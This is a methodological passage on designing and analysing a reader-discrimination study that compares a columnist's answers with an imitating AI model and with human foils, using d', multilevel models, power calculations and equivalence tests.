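The columnist answers all 36 questions in 80 to 120 words each, then answers them again six weeks later without looking at the first set. Comparing the two sets shows how consistent the columnist is and gives the ratings a real-person baseline. Half the pairs in the choice test can use answers from each session, so the result depends less on how the columnist phrased things on one day.

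Everyone who writes a foil gets the same word limit, and the researchers use the first answer that fits it, so they never have to cut a text or pick the best of several. They give all the answers the same typeface, quotation marks and dashes, and correct the spelling. Correcting spelling removes a sign of human authorship but may also remove one of the columnist's habits, so it suits a test of views better than a test of voice.

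Finally, the columnist marks the foils they agree with, so the researchers can tell which wrong picks still matched the columnist's opinion.

### What each foil is for

| Foil | Who writes it | What the contrast with the columnist tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model under test | Whether judges can find a difference of any kind |
| The unadapted model | The same underlying model, told only the columnist's name | Whether judges can reject a weaker imitation with a chatbot's habits |
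| The impersonator | A person who has studied the columns and tries to pass as the columnist | Whether judges can recognize the columnist when there is no machine to spot |
| The ally | Another columnist with similar views, answering as themselves | Whether judges know this columnist's voice and finer opinions, or only their general outlook |

Comparing the contrasts is more informative than looking at any one alone. Suppose judges distinguish the columnist from the unadapted model with a d' of 1.5, from the adapted model with a d' of 0.6, from the impersonator with 0.5, and from the ally with 1.2. Then adapting the model removed more than half of the detectable difference and made it about as convincing as the impersonator. The judges can also tell the columnist from someone who merely shares the columnist's views.

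If the d' against the ally were only 0.1, a low d' against the model would mean much less, because these judges would accept almost anyone with the right politics. If judges did well against both models but badly against both humans, they would probably be recognizing chatbots.

The unadapted model may not be weak if the columnist is famous, because its training data could include many of the columns. A single impersonator or ally might also be unusually good or bad. Using three of each, with 12 questions apiece, reduces that risk.

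### Separate judges for choosing and rating

The researchers recruit regular readers of the column and assign them at random to one of the two tasks.

Judges in the choice group see each question once, with the columnist's answer and one foil, and say which answer the columnist wrote. Each judge sees every kind of foil nine times, with the columnist's answer first in about half the pairs. Pairs are better than a five-choice test because the two models' answers are likely to resemble each other, and because pairs allow a separate d' for each kind of foil.

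Judges in the rating group see only one answer to each question, since remembering a first answer would turn the rating of a second into a comparison. Over the 36 questions, they see six answers from each of the four foils and six from each of the columnist's two sets. After practising on examples, they give separate marks for views and for manner.

Different groups of readers should do the ratings and the discrimination test, because one judgement can influence the other. This probably happened when the Dennett experts rated answers just after picking one. Sawant found that asking an AI judge about style traits and authorship in one request also changed its answers about the traits, so that study used separate requests. If there are too few expert readers for two groups, each expert could rate answers to half the questions and, a month later, take the discrimination test on the other half.

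Zhao and colleagues asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 100 after each choice, and then a written reason. The confidence ratings help show whether a score of 50% comes from guessing or from firm disagreement. The reasons show whether judges relied on the columnist's opinions, the wording or signs of machine writing. But Zhao's participants made only one choice each. Judges who make 36 choices will come to expect to be asked for a reason and may start choosing on grounds that are easy to explain, so it's safer to ask for reasons only on the last few pairs.

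### How many judgements the choice test needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a d' of 0.3, at which judges choose correctly 58.4% of the time. They use a two-sided test with a 5% error rate and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is called 80% power. The number of independent choices they need is:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49) / 0.084)² ≈ 275

The 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.5 and 0.49 are the standard deviations of a single choice when judges are right 50% and 58.4% of the time, and 0.084 is the margin above chance. Small differences are expensive to detect:

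| True d' | Correct choices | Independent choices for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 620 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 275 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 100 |
| 1.0 | 76% | 27 |

A one-sided test would need only about 217 choices to detect a d' of 0.3, but it would ignore reversals. *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR* (Christensen, 2023) uses one-sided tests, which make sense for food because a taster asked for the sweeter of two drinks has no reason to consistently choose the less sweet one. Judges of imitations, however, sometimes consistently pick the imitation as the real person.

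### Judges and questions as random effects

With nine choices per judge against each foil, 31 judges would make 279 choices per foil, but these choices aren't independent because judges differ in skill and questions differ in difficulty. The researchers want a result that holds for other readers and other questions, so they have to treat both the judges and the questions as samples, which statisticians call random effects.

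Samara (2026), in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*, explains how to do this for people guessing whether their speed-dating partners are interested in them. Each guess there depends on both the guesser and the partner, much as each choice here depends on the judge and the question. Adapted to a two-choice test, the model is:

probability of choosing the first answer = Φ(b + x(d' + u + v) / √2)

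Here x is 1 if the columnist's answer comes first and −1 if it comes second, and b is the judges' general preference for the first position. The judges' average sensitivity against the foil is d', u is how far this judge is above or below that average, and v is how much easier or harder this question is than average. Each foil needs its own d', u and v, because a question that helps judges spot the model may not help them spot the impersonator.

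Suppose that d' varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 between questions and 0.3 between judges. That is plausible, since experts' accuracy on the Dennett questions ranged from 20% to 80%, or from a d' of 0 to about 2. With J judges, the uncertainty in the average d' is then roughly:

(standard error)² = 0.5²/36 + 0.3²/J + 1.79²/(9J)

The three terms come from the questions, the judges and the randomness of single choices. A test with 31 judges has about 54% power to detect a d' of 0.3, and reaching 80% power takes about 100 judges. With 25 judges, the number of experts in the Dennett study, the smallest d' the test could detect with 80% power is about 0.44.

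More judges can't make up for too few questions, because the first term doesn't shrink as J grows. With only ten questions, the study's power would stay below 50% however many judges took part. Doubling the questions to 72, with each judge still seeing 36, would cut the judges needed from about 100 to 56, but the columnist would have to write 144 short answers.

Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, show how much a simpler analysis can understate uncertainty. In their artificial data, modelled on a real experiment, 106 people each judge whether the speakers in 40 videos are lying. The average d' is 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.38. If all 4,240 judgements were independent, the interval would extend only about 0.08 either side of 0. The judgements provide about as much information about the average d' as 190 independent ones would.

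Differences between the videos are probably the larger cause of the wide interval, though Zloteanu and Vuorre attribute it to differences between the judges. With 106 judges, individual differences largely average out, but with only 20 lies and 20 truths, chance has more effect on the result. Some speakers seem dishonest even when they tell the truth, and some answers may likewise sound like the columnist no matter who wrote them.

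These calculations are for a single columnist. To show that a method of building models works for people in general, a study also has to include multiple targets and treat them as a sample.

### Judges with perfect scores

Many researchers calculate a d' for each judge and average them. When a judge gets everything right, the usual half-response correction keeps d' finite, but its value then depends on the length of the test. A judge with nine correct choices out of nine gets a d' of 2.33, and one with 18 out of 18 gets 2.74.

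Very short tests make this much worse. Yan and colleagues calculated a d' for each participant from judgements of only two teammates. For somebody who judged one human and one AI, the half-response correction allows only three values: −1.35, 0 and 1.35. Two judgements per person can't show whether a minority could tell humans from AIs, although Yan and colleagues conclude from the individual results that discrimination was "uniformly poor".

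*The Statistical Costs of Two-Step Signal Detection Analyses* reports three sets of simulations in which calculating d' separately for each judge, with corrections for perfect scores, distorted the estimates and produced too many false positives in comparisons between conditions. The multilevel model avoids this problem by estimating all the judges together. It treats a perfect score on nine pairs as evidence that the judge is better than average, and uses the other judges' results to estimate by how much.

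### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no difference"

A non-significant result is compatible with a d' of 0, but it may be just as compatible with a d' of 0.4. To show that any difference is too small to matter, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends two one-sided tests. Before collecting data, the researchers choose an equivalence bound, the smallest difference they would care about. If the bound is 0.3 in either direction, they use one test to check whether they can rule out a d' of 0.3 or more, and the other to check whether they can rule out a d' of −0.3 or less. If they can rule out both, they can call the answers equivalent within that bound.

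This amounts to checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end. Suppose judges choose correctly 54.5% of the time, and treat the choices as independent for simplicity:

| Correct choices | 90% interval for d' | Significantly different from 0? | Equivalent within ±0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 of 275 | −0.01 to 0.34 | No | No |
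| 600 of 1,100 | 0.07 to 0.25 | Yes | Yes |

The smaller study is inconclusive. The larger one shows that judges can tell the answers apart, but not well enough to matter by the standard the researchers set. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* works through a similar pair of results and advises always reporting the bound with the conclusion.

Yan and colleagues write that their participants' sensitivity "collapses to chance levels". Their 95% interval for d' runs from −0.007 to 0.257, which implies a 90% interval from about 0.01 to 0.24. That estimate supports equivalence between the human and AI teammates within ±0.3, but not within ±0.2. For the creative writing task alone, the results were too uncertain to show equivalence even within ±0.3.

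Even statistical tutorials can blur the distinction between finding no difference and showing that two groups are equivalent. Samara describes two example groups as similar in sensitivity, although the interval for the difference in d' runs from −0.80 to 0.49. Samara simulated the groups with equal sensitivity, so the description is correct, but the interval alone couldn't have shown that.

An equivalence test for imitations needs both an upper and a lower bound on d'. In Christensen's version, which food scientists call a similarity test, d' can't be negative. If judges chose the model over the columnist 60% of the time, the actual d' would be −0.36, but that test would treat it as 0 and, with enough data, classify the two as similar.

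A tighter bound needs far more data. If the true d' is 0, showing equivalence within ±0.3 with 80% power takes about 300 independent choices, or about 125 judges in this design. If the true d' is 0.1, it takes about 500 independent choices. Zloteanu and Vuorre use a bound of ±0.1 as an example and call it arbitrary. Showing equivalence within ±0.1 would take about 2,700 independent choices, even if the true d' were 0.

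An average d' near 0 can also hide large differences between questions if judges spot the model on some and prefer it to the columnist on others. The researchers should therefore report both the average d' and how much it varies between questions.

### Reading the two results together

The table combines the results of the choice test with the marks for views. "Neither" means the columnist and the model were equivalent within the bound, and inconclusive results don't belong in any row. Marks are "high" if they are close to or above those for the columnist's own answers, and "low" if they are clearly below. Raters who don't know the columnist's opinions may give high marks to anything sensible, so the researchers should first check that answers the columnist disagreed with got lower marks.

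| Whose answers did judges choose? | Marks for the model's views | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The columnist's | High | The model has roughly the right opinions, but its wording or a chatbot habit gives it away. The judges' reasons should show which. |
| The columnist's | Low | The model gets opinions wrong and judges can tell it from the columnist. If its marks for manner are high, it is a shallow imitation that failed to pass. |
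| Neither | High | This is the best result for the model, provided that the same judges could reject the unadapted model and the ally. |
| Neither | Low | The model passes despite having the wrong opinions, probably because judges chose by manner. This is the typical result for a shallow imitation. |
| The model's | High | The model fits readers' idea of the columnist better than the columnist does. It may be too fluent or too predictable. |
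| The model's | Low | The model probably exaggerates the columnist's manner and gets their opinions wrong. |
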